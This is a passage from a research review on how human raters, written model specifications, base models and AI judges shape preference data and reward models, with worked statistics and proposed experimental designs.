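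To measure raters' discretion, Buyl and colleagues used two public datasets: the part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF that deals with harmlessness, and PKU-SafeRLHF, from Peking University. Neither comes with a complete list of the principles behind it. The researchers therefore borrowed the 21 opening statements from *Collective Constitutional AI*, which cover helpfulness, racism, free speech and other subjects. For each pair of answers, GPT-4o took one principle at a time and judged which answer fitted it better, or whether neither did. There were three possible results:

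- **Consensus:** at least one principle favors an answer, and none favors the other. The principles settle the choice.
- **Conflict:** some principles favor one answer and some the other. "Take an aspirin" may be more helpful, for example, while "See a doctor" fits better with referring people to experts. The rater has to decide which principle matters more.
- **Indifference:** no principle favors either answer, so the rater can choose for any reason.

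Between 15% and 20% of the pairs involved a conflict. The rest were cases of consensus or indifference. Buyl and colleagues then calculated how often raters went against a consensus, which they call arbitrariness:

arbitrariness = consensus pairs where the rater chose the other answer / all consensus pairs

The result was 28.9% for HH-RLHF and 14.4% for PKU-SafeRLHF. If raters either followed the consensus or picked at random, the HH-RLHF figure would mean they picked at random in about 58% of these cases.

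"Arbitrariness" may be too strong a word, because nobody had asked the raters to follow these 21 principles. A rater might have had a good reason that was not on the list. A consensus can also rest on a single principle if the other 20 favor neither response.

GPT-4o's own mistakes also affect the measured rate. If it misidentified the consensus choice in 10% of cases, independently of any mistakes by the raters, the raters' true rate of departure in HH-RLHF would be about 24%, not 28.9%. If it did so in 20% of cases, the true rate would be about 15%.

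GPT-4o was also tested, and it opposed the consensus less than 1% of the time in both datasets. This result is little evidence of its judgment, since the consensus came from its own verdicts, as Buyl and colleagues acknowledge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a better check, opposed the consensus in 9.3% of HH-RLHF cases, so the verdicts were not peculiar to GPT-4o. But models could decline to choose when neither answer seemed better, and the calculation left those cases out. The human datasets mostly record a choice for every pair, which makes people look more arbitrary than the models.

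### Which principles win

Conflicts reveal something different, namely which principles raters put first. Buyl and colleagues counted how often raters sided with each principle when it conflicted with another. They then gave every principle a priority, w, using the same function that connects reward scores with raters' choices:

P(rater sides with principle A over principle B) = σ(w_A − w_B)

In HH-RLHF, raters gave the highest priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty, and ranked helpfulness, obedience and free speech near the bottom. This is partly expected from data about avoiding harm, and it supports the view that whoever designs the task has a lot of influence. However, raters did not treat any principle as absolute, since they did not favor any one principle in every conflict.

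PKU-SafeRLHF gives a clearer sign that the question put to raters noticeably changes the priorities their labels encode. It has separate labels for which answer is better overall, which is more helpful and which is safer. Buyl and colleagues ranked the principles according to each set of labels and counted how many pairs of principles changed order. The helpfulness ranking differed from the overall one for 26% of pairs, and the safety ranking for 32%.

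These priorities did not carry over well into the language models the researchers trained. In HH-RLHF, a reward model built from Llama-3 ordered only 14% of the pairs differently from the human raters. The language model trained with reward models of this kind ordered 71% differently, about the same as before that training (69%). Buyl and colleagues measured this by asking the language model to compare answers, so it might still have learned to write answers closer to what raters preferred.

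### When models read the same specification differently

A longer specification can resolve some conflicts, but it can also create new ones. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for such conflicts in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They sampled 150,000 pairs from a list of 3,307 values and had AI models write requests that forced a choice between the values in each pair. One request was for a one-paragraph promise to a company's board, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud would definitely halve its costs.

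Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favored each value. In a varied set of about 300,000 requests, at least two models disagreed significantly on more than 220,000, and most of the models disagreed on more than 70,000.

Models from different companies could disagree because their rule writers want different things. But five of the models came from OpenAI, and the researchers treated them as having the same specification. These five also disagreed strongly on more than 26,000 requests. To see whether the Model Spec was part of the problem, the researchers had three AI raters check the OpenAI models' answers against it. The table shows the raters' majority verdicts on random samples of 1,000 requests.

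| Requests | All five models complied | None complied |
|---|---|---|
| Any request | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| Requests on which OpenAI's models disagreed strongly | 17.9% | 5.1% |

When five different answers all break the rules, the rules may be impossible to satisfy. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues found such a conflict between the instruction to assume users have good intentions and the restrictions on dangerous information. If a request could serve either research or harm, a model may break one rule by answering and the other by refusing. The researchers designed the requests to create such conflicts, so the percentages don't show how often conflicts arise in ordinary use.

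The three AI raters also disagreed about what the rules meant. Across 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet found a problem in 48% of them, while OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in about 36%. On average, two of them agreed 72% of the time. With those rates, chance alone would produce 52% agreement, so

kappa = (72% − 52%) / (100% − 52%) = 0.42

Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. Claude rated the answer as breaking the rule on factual accuracy because it left out two well-established theories, while o3 rated it acceptable because nothing in it was false. A company that used one of these models as its AI rater would be training on that model's interpretation of the rule, whether or not it matched what the authors meant.

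The twelve models showed some company-wide patterns. Claude models tended to favor ethical responsibility, Gemini models tended to favor emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and Grok tended to favor efficiency. Each company's rule writers could explain these patterns, but the companies also use different base models, training data and raters.

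## The view that the base model and AI raters decide

On this view, much of what looks like human judgment in preference data and reward models comes from the base model the reward model is built on and from the AI raters that label some of the data.

### Every word as an answer

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A reward model can score any answer, so a researcher can use one to score every token in the vocabulary as a reply to a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The resulting ranking includes answers that nobody would have thought to test.

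Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* to find out how much the base model matters. Several of them had earlier examined ten leading reward models, six based on Meta's Llama and four on Google's Gemma. One developer had trained a model of each kind on the same preference data. That developer's Gemma-based model scored variants of "Love" highest, while its Llama-based model scored variants of "Freedom" highest. Across all ten models, the choice of base model accounted for over a quarter of the variance in how much their token rankings differed.

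For the new study, the researchers wrote 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. To save computing time, they scored words from two psychological dictionaries instead of the whole vocabulary. One dictionary covers agency, meaning the pursuit of individual goals (success, freedom, ability), and communion, meaning relationships with others (love, family, friendship).

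When asked about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the worst thing, so the models were not simply giving certain words high scores whatever the question. The difference was 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations (Cohen's d), about the same as in the earlier made-up example of two groups whose ratings of one comment overlapped heavily.

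Communion words outnumbered agency words among the ten top-scoring tokens for both groups of models, but the gap was larger for the Gemma-based models. Their top ten averaged five communion words and no agency words, compared with 3.7 and 2.3 for the Llama-based models.

The second dictionary covers moral themes. On questions about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed on questions about the worst thing, so the other differences are harder to interpret as values.

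Three developers made eight of these ten models, so the models are not ten independent tests. Three of the four Gemma-based models also have 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while none of the Llama-based models has more than 8 billion.

### Tracing the difference back to pretraining

Developers often build reward models from chat models, which have already been trained on preferences. To test whether the difference predated that training, Christian and colleagues measured how likely a small Llama and a small Gemma were to answer with particular agency and communion nouns. Both the chat and pretrained versions showed the same split as the reward models.

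The researchers also adapted the equation behind direct preference optimization, which calculates a reward from how training changes a model's probabilities. The equation works for any two models, so one can treat Llama as if it were Gemma after further training and calculate the reward that would have produced the change. If Gemma gives a token with probability p and Llama gives it with probability q, the implied reward increases with log(q/p).

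That ratio can be huge for tokens neither model would ever use. If p is one in a billion and q is one in a million, log(q/p) is 6.9, compared with 1.4 for a word that Gemma gives 10% of the time and Llama 40%. The researchers therefore weighted the ratio by the average probability:

score = ½(p + q) × log(q / p)

The common word now scores 0.35 and the rare one almost zero. To check the measure, the researchers trained a Gemma model to answer with ten words such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". When they tested it in the format used for training, all ten words ranked highest.

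In the comparison of Gemma with Llama, "Freedom" had the highest score and "Love" the lowest, apart from a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of chat models from the two families, which ranged from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The gap generally grew with model size.

This is good evidence that the difference began in pretraining, but it does not identify the cause. Google and Meta could have used different text, filters or training methods.

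### How far more preference data narrows the gap

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from a Llama and a Gemma chat model, using the same data and settings for both. One dataset, Skywork, had about 77,000 comparisons. The researchers scored the full vocabulary after every 1,000 training steps. The gap between the models was widest at the start, narrowed early and leveled off before the halfway point without closing. Scores for agency words such as "choice" had risen in the Gemma-based model, and scores for communion words such as "families" had risen in the Llama-based one.

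With subsets of a second dataset, the gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models shrank as the number of comparisons rose from 13,000 to 106,000, and closing it took roughly 100,000 or more. A Qwen-based reward model leaned towards communion even more than the Gemma-based one, and it still differed from the other two even with the largest amount of data.

The researchers also tested a Llama-based and a Gemma-based model that another team had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. The two models still differed greatly. But that team's technique preserves the base model's ability to write text, and it may also preserve the base model's leanings.

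A hundred thousand comparisons is a small number for a large company. Meta collected about 1.4 million for Llama 2. The controlled runs also used small models and adjusted only a limited set of added parameters, so fuller training might have moved the models further. These runs don't show that the preference for love or freedom would survive a company's whole training process.

The content of the comparisons may matter more than their number. Raters' choices can shift a model's leaning on a value only if the answers they compare differ on that value, and Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that ordinary sets of answers often don't. A million comparisons about code and mathematics might barely change the scores for love and freedom.

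### How much AI raters label

Skywork mixed human and AI judgments. *Skywork-Reward* (2024), which introduced the dataset, lists 7,221 comparisons labeled by people and 8,504 labeled by GPT-4, out of about 80,000. *RM-R1* (2025) found that in about 30% of the data, the rejected answers contained a chat formatting marker and the accepted ones did not. A reward model could get these comparisons right by detecting the marker, without learning anybody's values.

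The share of preference data that AI raters label is unknown, but Lambert says in *Lecture 7* of a course on RLHF that AI feedback has become the default. One human comparison costs roughly $1 to $10 or more, while an AI rating costs less than a cent. Lambert cites studies that got the best results by sending most items to AI raters and the hard ones to people. Leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, so people still do some of the rating.

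Models also affect which choices stay in a dataset. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data is the Algorithm*, examined five open preference datasets, only a few of which had explicit human scores. They scored the answers with a separate reward model, which in four of the datasets gave the answer labeled as preferred the higher score only 70% to 80% of the time. They then used these scores and other AI ratings to select a smaller mixture, and models trained on it performed better than models trained on the best original dataset. But the reward model was based on Llama, so a disagreement with it does not prove that the original choice was wrong. This kind of filtering can replace a person's judgment with a model's.

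### Favoritism and the order of answers

If AI raters favored answers from their own model family, they could pass on that family's habits. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four families of openly available models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi). Raters from every family compared answers from every pair of families on 194 prompts, making 9,312 judgments in total. Raters judged answers from other models in their own family, but never their own answers.

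To test whether raters favor their own family's answers, Awuni and colleagues held the answers fixed and changed the rater, much as studies of judges compare rulings on similar cases. Comparing a rater's support for its own family with its support for the others would mostly measure the quality of the answers, because raters in general preferred Qwen's answers and disliked Yi's. By that measure, the Qwen rater looks heavily biased, with a gap of 16 percentage points, and the Yi rater looks neutral. The table shows how often each family's answers won, with ties counted as half a win.

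| Family that wrote the answers | Rater from the same family | Average of the other three raters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% |

All four families got between 3.4 and 8.4 points of extra support from their own rater. To check whether better answers explained this, the researchers used 248 comparisons on which two people had independently agreed. Accounting for the human verdicts did not reduce the effect.

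Each rater judged every pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped, so that a habit of choosing the first answer could not be mistaken for favoritism. If a rater picked the first answer both times, each answer had one win and the pair counted as a tie.

Such habits were common. Swapping the order changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs overall and in 78.8% for the Gemma rater. Random inconsistency can't produce rates that high, because a rater that picks a given answer with probability p in either order will change the winner with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. A rater that ignores the content and picks the first answer with probability q will change the winner with probability q² + (1 − q)², which matches Gemma's rate when q is about 0.88.

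Counting reversed pairs as ties also discards any real favoritism in them. In pairs where the rater kept the same choice, the average lift was 21 points instead of 6.7. But the 21-point figure comes from a selected set of pairs, in which the more consistent raters have more weight.

Familiarity may explain part of the favoritism. Text from a rater's own family was about twice as predictable to that rater, token for token, as text from other families. Adjusting for predictability reduced the statistical link between shared family and support by 61%. This does not show that predictability caused the favoritism, since good writing may also be easier to predict.

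The mix of raters also affected individual results. When one rater on a panel came from the same model family as one of the two candidates, the panel reached a different result from a balanced panel of all four families in 18.5% of comparisons. The makeup of human rater pools has a similar effect. The study covers older open models and English prompts, so the size of the effect may differ for the raters that companies use now.

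### Why 32 raters are worth only a few

A balanced panel can offset favoritism but not mistakes that its members share. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured such shared mistakes in nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, the models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labeled each item, and a model's answer counted as an error if it differed from the majority's.

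If k is the number of raters and φ is the average correlation between their errors, then

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With nine raters and a φ of 0.391, the result is 2.2 effective votes. Even an unlimited number of raters with the same correlation would provide only 1/φ, or about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% expected from independent raters of the same quality. Kohli also found about two effective votes on a task closer to preference labeling, in which the models chose the better of two answers.

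The models never saw each other's votes, so a panel effect can't explain their agreement. Some items may be hard for every model, but Kohli estimated that difficulty accounts for at most about a third of the shortfall. Shared training text and methods are a plausible source of the rest.

In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) asked how well a panel of models reproduces the full range of human answers, not only the majority answer. They compared the votes of 32 models with the labels of 100 people on each item, then calculated how many randomly chosen human labels would have matched those people's labels equally well.

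If people split 60%, 30% and 10% over three labels on an item, and 95% of the models choose the first label and 5% the second, the models' squared error is 0.35² + 0.25² + 0.10², or 0.195. The expected error of m random human labels is (1 − 0.6² − 0.3² − 0.1²)/m, or 0.54/m. The two are equal when m is 2.8, so on this item the whole panel is about as accurate as three human labels. The actual calculation averages the errors over all items before comparing them.

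Measured by error, the 32 models were equivalent to 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 human labels on three language tasks. Measured by how varied their departures from the human answers were, they were equivalent to 4.2 to 6.5. The two measures can differ because raters can disagree with each other in many ways and still, as a group, be far from the human answers. On human-rated toxicity comments, a different panel of 32 was equivalent to only 1.5 labels by error and 2.8 by variety.

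Li and colleagues project that doubling the number of models from 32 to 64 would add at most about 0.1 of a human label. Changing which models were used helped more. In panels of five or seven, replacing one or two of the most accurate models with weaker but less similar ones increased variety by 25% to 56% and slightly improved accuracy.

Models that make similar errors can still differ in how strict they are. Lin (2026), in *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, created 880 AI raters by combining 11 models with different instructions and scoring methods, and had them all assess the same 189 interviews. The choice of model explained 30.0% of the variance in symptom scores, compared with 10.5% for stable differences between patients. Two randomly chosen raters with acceptable accuracy disagreed on 40% of patients when deciding who needed further assessment.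 Most of this disagreement came from different thresholds, but the raters still disagreed on 18% of patients when they had to select equal numbers.

### Whose views AI raters match

Similar mistakes would matter more if they consistently favored one group of people. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) tested for this by comparing the labels of GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash with those of individual human raters in four datasets on toxicity, offensiveness and politeness.

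The models did not consistently agree more with raters of any particular gender, race or education level. They agreed somewhat more with White raters about offensiveness and politeness, but more with non-White raters in one of the toxicity datasets. The estimated probabilities of agreement with different groups ranged only from 0.46 to 0.55. How much the raters disagreed with one another predicted the models' agreement far better than demographics did.

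This counts against the idea that AI raters stand in for one demographic group. But the study divided people into broad pairs, such as White and non-White, which can hide differences between smaller groups. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) shows how such averages can mislead. Across 23 models, instructions to judge as a member of a particular group had little effect on average agreement with that group, but they brought the models closer to some groups and moved them further from others, especially minority groups.

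AI raters also agree with people less when the judgment is more subjective. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared how five AI raters and three people scored answers to questions about culture. For the quality of the answers, the correlation between AI and human scores was 88% as high as the correlation between people's scores. For two criteria that were more subjective, it was 58% and 66% as high.

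AI raters and people sometimes agree on the qualities of two answers but disagree about which qualities matter most. In one case from *JudgeProfile* (2026), both groups found one answer warmer and more persuasive and the other more direct. The AI raters preferred the warmer answer by 15 to 6, while the people preferred the direct one by 4 to 3. The case included only seven people, and one answer was cut off partway, so it illustrates this kind of disagreement but doesn't show how common it is.

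Agreement between different models doesn't prove that they are neutral. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used three AI raters with different political leanings, and they agreed closely (kappa of 0.84 to 0.91). Their scores averaged +50 for a clearly left-wing answer and −62 for a clearly right-wing one, but they gave a balanced answer +15.5. Either that answer leaned slightly left, or all three raters scored neutral answers as slightly left-wing.

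### Whether this only moves the question further back

People wrote most of the text that base models learn from, and employees at AI companies decided what to include. Raters and written rules then shaped the chat models now used as AI raters. An AI rater may therefore pass on the judgments of people who rated an earlier model years ago. Its labels also depend on whoever writes its instructions. Berlin and Swanda changed up to 59% of one model's labels by replacing a definition. On this reply, the models pass on human judgment, and the question is whose judgment it was originally.

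That may be true of a model's values but not of all its habits. Presumably nobody wanted Gemma to favor whichever answer came first, or Yi to favor other Yi models. In Lin's study, reversing the meaning of the answer letters changed the share of patients who screened positive by a median of 21 percentage points, even though the interviews stayed the same. Even a model's values may come from too many people to identify. Millions of people wrote the pretraining text, and there is no sign that anyone at Google or Meta intended their models to rank love above freedom or the reverse.

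To tell whether a lean comes from people or from training, researchers would need to pretrain models that differ in only one respect. If Gemma's lean towards communion disappeared when they removed certain texts, its source would be the people who wrote and selected those texts. If it changed when they kept the same text but altered the training method or random starting point, training itself would be responsible. Christian and colleagues found the lean consistently across model sizes, so it is unlikely to be an accident of a single run. But models in one family tend to share both text and training method, so this consistency can't show which of the two is responsible.

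Experiments on AI raters would be cheaper. Awuni and colleagues propose varying how predictable an answer is while keeping its quality constant. If favoritism rose with predictability, researchers would not need to look for people who preferred that model family's answers. Researchers could also ask people to judge the same comparisons as the AI raters, or give the same opinion surveys to reward models and people. A close match with one group would make a human source plausible, especially if that group's writing or ratings were in the training data. If no group shared the pattern and it persisted under different instructions, training would be the more likely explanation.

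## Isolating the effect of who rates and who writes the rules

Much of the evidence for these four views comes from studies where several things varied at once. PRISM participants in different regions talked about different subjects, OpenAI both selected and instructed its raters, and Llama and Gemma may differ in training text as well as training method. AI developers can avoid this problem by using random assignment, as courts do, and they can also train the same model more than once.

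### Three effects to measure

A rater's effect on a label is the individual effect from the court studies. If p_i(A) is the probability that a random member of group A calls item i harmful, then

effect on labels = average over items of [p_i(B) − p_i(A)]

Either group can be a single person. Differences in opposite directions cancel out in this average, so researchers also need to calculate it separately for different kinds of content.

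The choice of rater pool can also affect a reward model. To measure the effect, researchers have two pools label the same items, fit a separate reward model to each pool's labels, and count how often the two models prefer different answers to new prompts. They can't measure it by mixing the pools within one dataset, because each label also changes the model's scores for other items.

Rule writers can affect a trained model's behavior. To isolate this effect, researchers train otherwise identical models on documents by different writers and compare their behavior.

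| Effect | What varies | What stays the same | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater on a label | Who rates | Items, guidelines | Raters in each group, some items for each rater |
| Rater pool on a reward model | Who supplies the labels | Items, base model, settings | Draws of raters from each pool, training runs |
| Rule writers on a trained model | Who writes | Brief, base model, prompts, AI rater | Groups of writers from each pool, training runs |

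### Assigning items to raters

Preference data arrive in batches, and each batch may contain answers from a different version of the model. If one group of raters worked mostly in June and another in July, comparing their labels would partly compare two models. Researchers should therefore sort items into batches by week, language and subject, assign the items in each batch at random to the raters working on it, and compare raters only within a batch. They should also randomize the order of the items and of the two answers.

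Some items should go to every rater. If 100 raters label 100 items each, with 20 items shared by all of them and every other item rated three times, the 10,000 ratings cover nearly 2,700 items. The shared items allow direct comparisons between raters, and the rest show whether a difference holds across a wide range of content.

A balance check tests whether items were randomly assigned to groups. Researchers compare the groups' items on features that existed before anyone rated them, such as topic, length and the model that wrote the answers. If two groups get 200 items each and 10% of all items concern medicine, chance will typically produce a gap of about 3 percentage points between the groups. A gap of 15 points would suggest that the assignment wasn't random. Even with random assignment, checking many features will produce a few false alarms.

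Lowe, Sales and Gagnon-Bartsch (2026) point out in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* that random assignment balances groups only on average. They had a language model compare cases on how likely each was to have a certain outcome, then used these comparisons to adjust for chance differences between groups. Poor predictions do not bias the result, because they don't depend on which group a case is in. In a trial of free access to scientific papers, the best adjustment improved precision as much as adding nearly 50% more papers would have. With preference data, a model could read the prompt and answers and predict the label in the same way.

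Even when a lottery is used, raters may skip items they dislike, and companies may remove raters afterwards, either of which can undo the randomization. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), a separate team could exclude raters for low agreement with others. It excluded one, and restoring that person's 14 reviews changed the main result only from 72.4% to 72.3%. But such a rule can change the makeup of the pool, as a consistency filter can, so researchers should report results with and without the excluded raters.

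### Separating a strict rater from a harmful item

Overlap between raters also makes it possible to estimate how strict each one is. Education researchers have long done this for examiners, with models named after the mathematician Georg Rasch. For a yes-or-no question about a social media comment, the model is

log(P(yes) / P(no)) = comment's hatefulness − question's difficulty − rater's severity

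A question is difficult if only very hateful comments get a yes, so a question about genocide is more difficult than one about disrespect. A severe rater, in this model, is one who is less likely to call a comment hateful. If a comment's hatefulness is 1 and the question's difficulty is 0, a rater with severity 0 says yes 73% of the time and a rater with severity 1 says yes 50% of the time. Questions with more than two possible answers need an extra term for each step up the scale. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) used this model to combine answers to ten questions into a single score for each comment.

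The same difference between two groups on this scale can correspond to very different gaps in percentage points. If 40% of group A and 70% of group B call a comment hateful, the groups differ by 1.25 on the model's scale. For a blatant comment that 90% of group A call hateful, the same difference predicts that 97% of group B will. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 7 even though neither group treats the second comment specially.

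When raters do treat some content differently, the model must include an interaction term, which corrects for a particular rater on a particular kind of content. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) estimated such terms for nine AI raters, on a scale derived from the ratings of 11,143 people. All nine called comments hateful more readily than the median person did. They were especially likely to answer yes to the overall question about hate speech, but most were less likely than their general severity predicted to find dehumanization, violence or genocide in a comment.

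Of the 90 interaction terms between raters and questions, 30 were statistically significant. Even at the study's loosest significance threshold, chance would produce only about nine. The AI raters also set a lower bar for comments about Muslims and generally a higher one for comments about gay people.

If a rater gives each item only one rating, researchers can't tell an unusual opinion about that item from a moment's inattention. They can separate the two by repeating items or by asking several questions about each one. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) uses the second method. Its model has one term for a rater's severity on a particular question and another for the rater's bias towards the person or thing being assessed.

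Interactions between raters and the cases they rate can be large. In Lin's study of depression ratings, 8.1% of the variance in symptom scores came from models differing in how they scored particular patients relative to others, nearly as much as came from stable differences between patients.

### Comparisons hide strictness but not values

A rater's severity doesn't affect which of two answers they choose, because the choice depends only on the gap between the scores. The remaining differences between raters are in how consistently they choose and what they consider good.

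*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a common way to account for consistency, which gives each rater j a number λ:

P(rater j prefers answer 1) = σ(λ_j × (r₁ − r₂))

A rater with a λ of 0 chooses at random, and a higher λ means more consistent choices. But every rater with a positive λ favors the same answer, so this model can't represent two people who want different things. Representing them requires a term for the rater's values, like the one for religious answers in the earlier example.

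As with judges, estimates for individual raters are noisy when there are few cases. Partial pooling moves each rater's estimate towards the average, and moves it further when there is less data. If the average rater calls 50% of items harmful and raters' true rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, the estimate for a rater who called 8 out of 10 items harmful is 59%, while the estimate for one who called 160 out of 200 harmful is 77%. *PEBS* (2026) applies partial pooling to reward models, because the usual approach of fitting one model to all raters' data describes an average rater who may not resemble any actual one.

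A simpler test can show whether raters have lasting habits. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) studied how raters explained their labels, and shuffled the raters' names among each item's responses 5,000 times. In one dataset, the average effect of the rater was about six times as large with the real names as with the shuffled ones. A test for a difference between groups should instead shuffle group membership among raters, keeping each person's ratings together.

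### Panels of raters

Many datasets combine three ratings by majority vote. Suppose that raters in group A call an item harmful with a probability of 0.4 and those in group B with a probability of 0.7, and that they all work alone. With two A raters and one B rater, the majority says "harmful" if both A raters do, or if exactly one does and the B rater agrees:

0.4² + (2 × 0.4 × 0.6) × 0.7 = 0.16 + 0.336 = 49.6%

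| Panel | Majority verdicts of "harmful" |
|---|---|
| AAA | 35.2% |
| AAB | 49.6% |
| ABB | 65.8% |
| BBB | 78.4% |

Adding one B rater raises the rate by 14.4 points. This is a composition effect, since no rater has influenced another. Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) built a system that lets developers choose the mix of raters. It predicts how each rater in a dataset would label an item, then takes the verdict of a simulated jury with the chosen mix. When practitioners chose more diverse juries, 14% of the classifications changed.

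A panel effect can arise only if raters confer or see each other's votes, as they do in some projects. In *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024), raters first labeled samples separately, then looked at the majority's answers and flagged those they disagreed with. They discussed the flagged samples as a group and usually reached a consensus. The majority could influence raters even before the discussion, since a rater who sees its answer may decide not to object.

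In *Annotator in the Loop* (2024), raters met weekly to discuss examples. Agreement among them, on a standard measure, was on average 0.248 higher than in conventionally labeled data. They may have understood the task better or adopted one another's opinions, and comparing two separate datasets can't show which.

Researchers can measure a panel effect by recording everyone's vote before discussion, randomly assigning who confers with whom, and then comparing A raters' final votes in AAA and AAB groups. If the B rater's presence raised each A rater's probability from 0.4 to 0.5, and votes were otherwise independent, the majority rate in AAB groups would be 60.0%. The composition effect would account for 14.4 points of the increase over AAA, and the panel effect for 10.4 points.

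*The Benefit of Collective Intelligence in Community-Based Content Moderation* (2026) comes close to this design. Pairs of people judged whether social media posts were misleading. The researchers varied the political parties represented in each pair and whether political identity was visible, and concluded that visible political signals limited the benefit of working together. The study was small, with 216 valid evaluations across six treatment groups. To reduce waiting, the researchers sometimes paired people with whoever was available, so assignment was not fully random.

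Groups that discuss their decisions may also reach different verdicts by chance. Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021) tested this in *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?* by changing people's pseudonyms between rounds, so that the same jury could decide again without its members knowing they had worked together before. Without such repeats, a researcher could mistake a chance change in verdict for the effect of a new member.

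### Why raters count more than ratings

A dataset with 10,000 ratings from 100 people contains much less information about those people's group than 10,000 ratings from different people would. If the correlation between two ratings by the same rater is 0.1, then with 100 ratings per rater

effective ratings = 10,000 / (1 + (100 − 1) × 0.1) = 917

Collecting ten times as many ratings from the same 100 people would raise the effective sample size only to 991, while spreading the original 10,000 ratings over 1,000 people would raise it to 5,263. This calculation applies to comparisons between groups of raters. When the same raters judge two AI models, their general strictness affects both models' ratings and largely cancels out.

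Ignoring who gave which rating can make results look too certain. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) used ratings from existing datasets to simulate comparisons between a model whose labels resembled human ratings and a worse one with 30% of its responses randomly altered. With 5,000 ratings from the DICES dataset, the p-value for the difference in accuracy was 0.019 when they ignored that the same raters had labeled many items, and 0.045 when they accounted for it.

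The problem was larger in a toxicity dataset where a different set of raters labeled each batch of 20 comments. Accounting for the batches raised the number of ratings needed for a significant result from 500 to 2,500 on four of eight measures. The researchers tried only a few dataset sizes, so the true increase could be from about twofold to tenfold.

Such an analysis requires each rater to have the same anonymous ID across items. Pandita and colleagues note that public datasets often omit these IDs.

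### An experiment on rule writers

The same logic applies to specifications. To compare two pools, such as AI company employees and the general public, researchers need several documents from each, so they can measure how much documents differ between groups from the same pool. They could randomly draw ten groups from each pool, give all of them the same brief, and train models on the resulting documents with the same base model, prompts, AI rater and settings.

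The brief given to each pool of writers should fix the length and format of the documents, because a difference in length could otherwise look like a difference in values. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) compared 339 sets of rules for robots using a single model, and longer sets tended to give better results. The same editors should prepare every document without knowing who wrote it. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, researchers edited only the public's document.

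The brief also has to make rule writers choose between things they want. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,000 discussions in which AI agents, each representing a simulated person, wrote rules for groups of AI agents working together. The simulated people were easily satisfied, and every discussion ended at the first opportunity. The researchers then had the agents divide a fixed budget among four priorities, which produced more varied outcomes. The brief could similarly ask rule writers to settle specific conflicts, such as one between privacy and helpfulness.

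Huang and colleagues used the same harmful prompts to train both models, but later suggested that prompts tailored to the public's principles might have worked better. However, if each model were trained on different prompts, the prompts could also cause differences between the models. Researchers could avoid this by writing prompts relevant to every document and using the whole set for all the models.

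They also need measures on which scores have room to change. *MedConstBench* (2026) tested ten models with four constitutions on medical ethics. Scores for acting in the patient's interest were already high and barely changed under any constitution, while scores for respecting patients' autonomy and for justice changed most.

### How many groups and how many training runs

Training the same model twice on the same data can give different results, because chance affects details such as the order of the examples. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) trained five models for each combination of base model and dataset, changing only the random seed, the number that determines these details. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model's harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across the five seeds, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.04.

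Let s_g be the standard deviation between documents by groups from the same pool, and s_r the standard deviation between training runs on the same document. With G groups per pool and R runs per document, the standard error of the difference between the pools is

√(2 × (s_g² / G + s_r² / (G × R)))

The table assumes that both standard deviations are 0.04. Nobody has measured s_g, so that value is only a guess.

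| Groups per pool | Runs per document | Models trained | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.080 |
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 0.059 |
| 5 | 2 | 20 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 1 | 20 | 0.025 |

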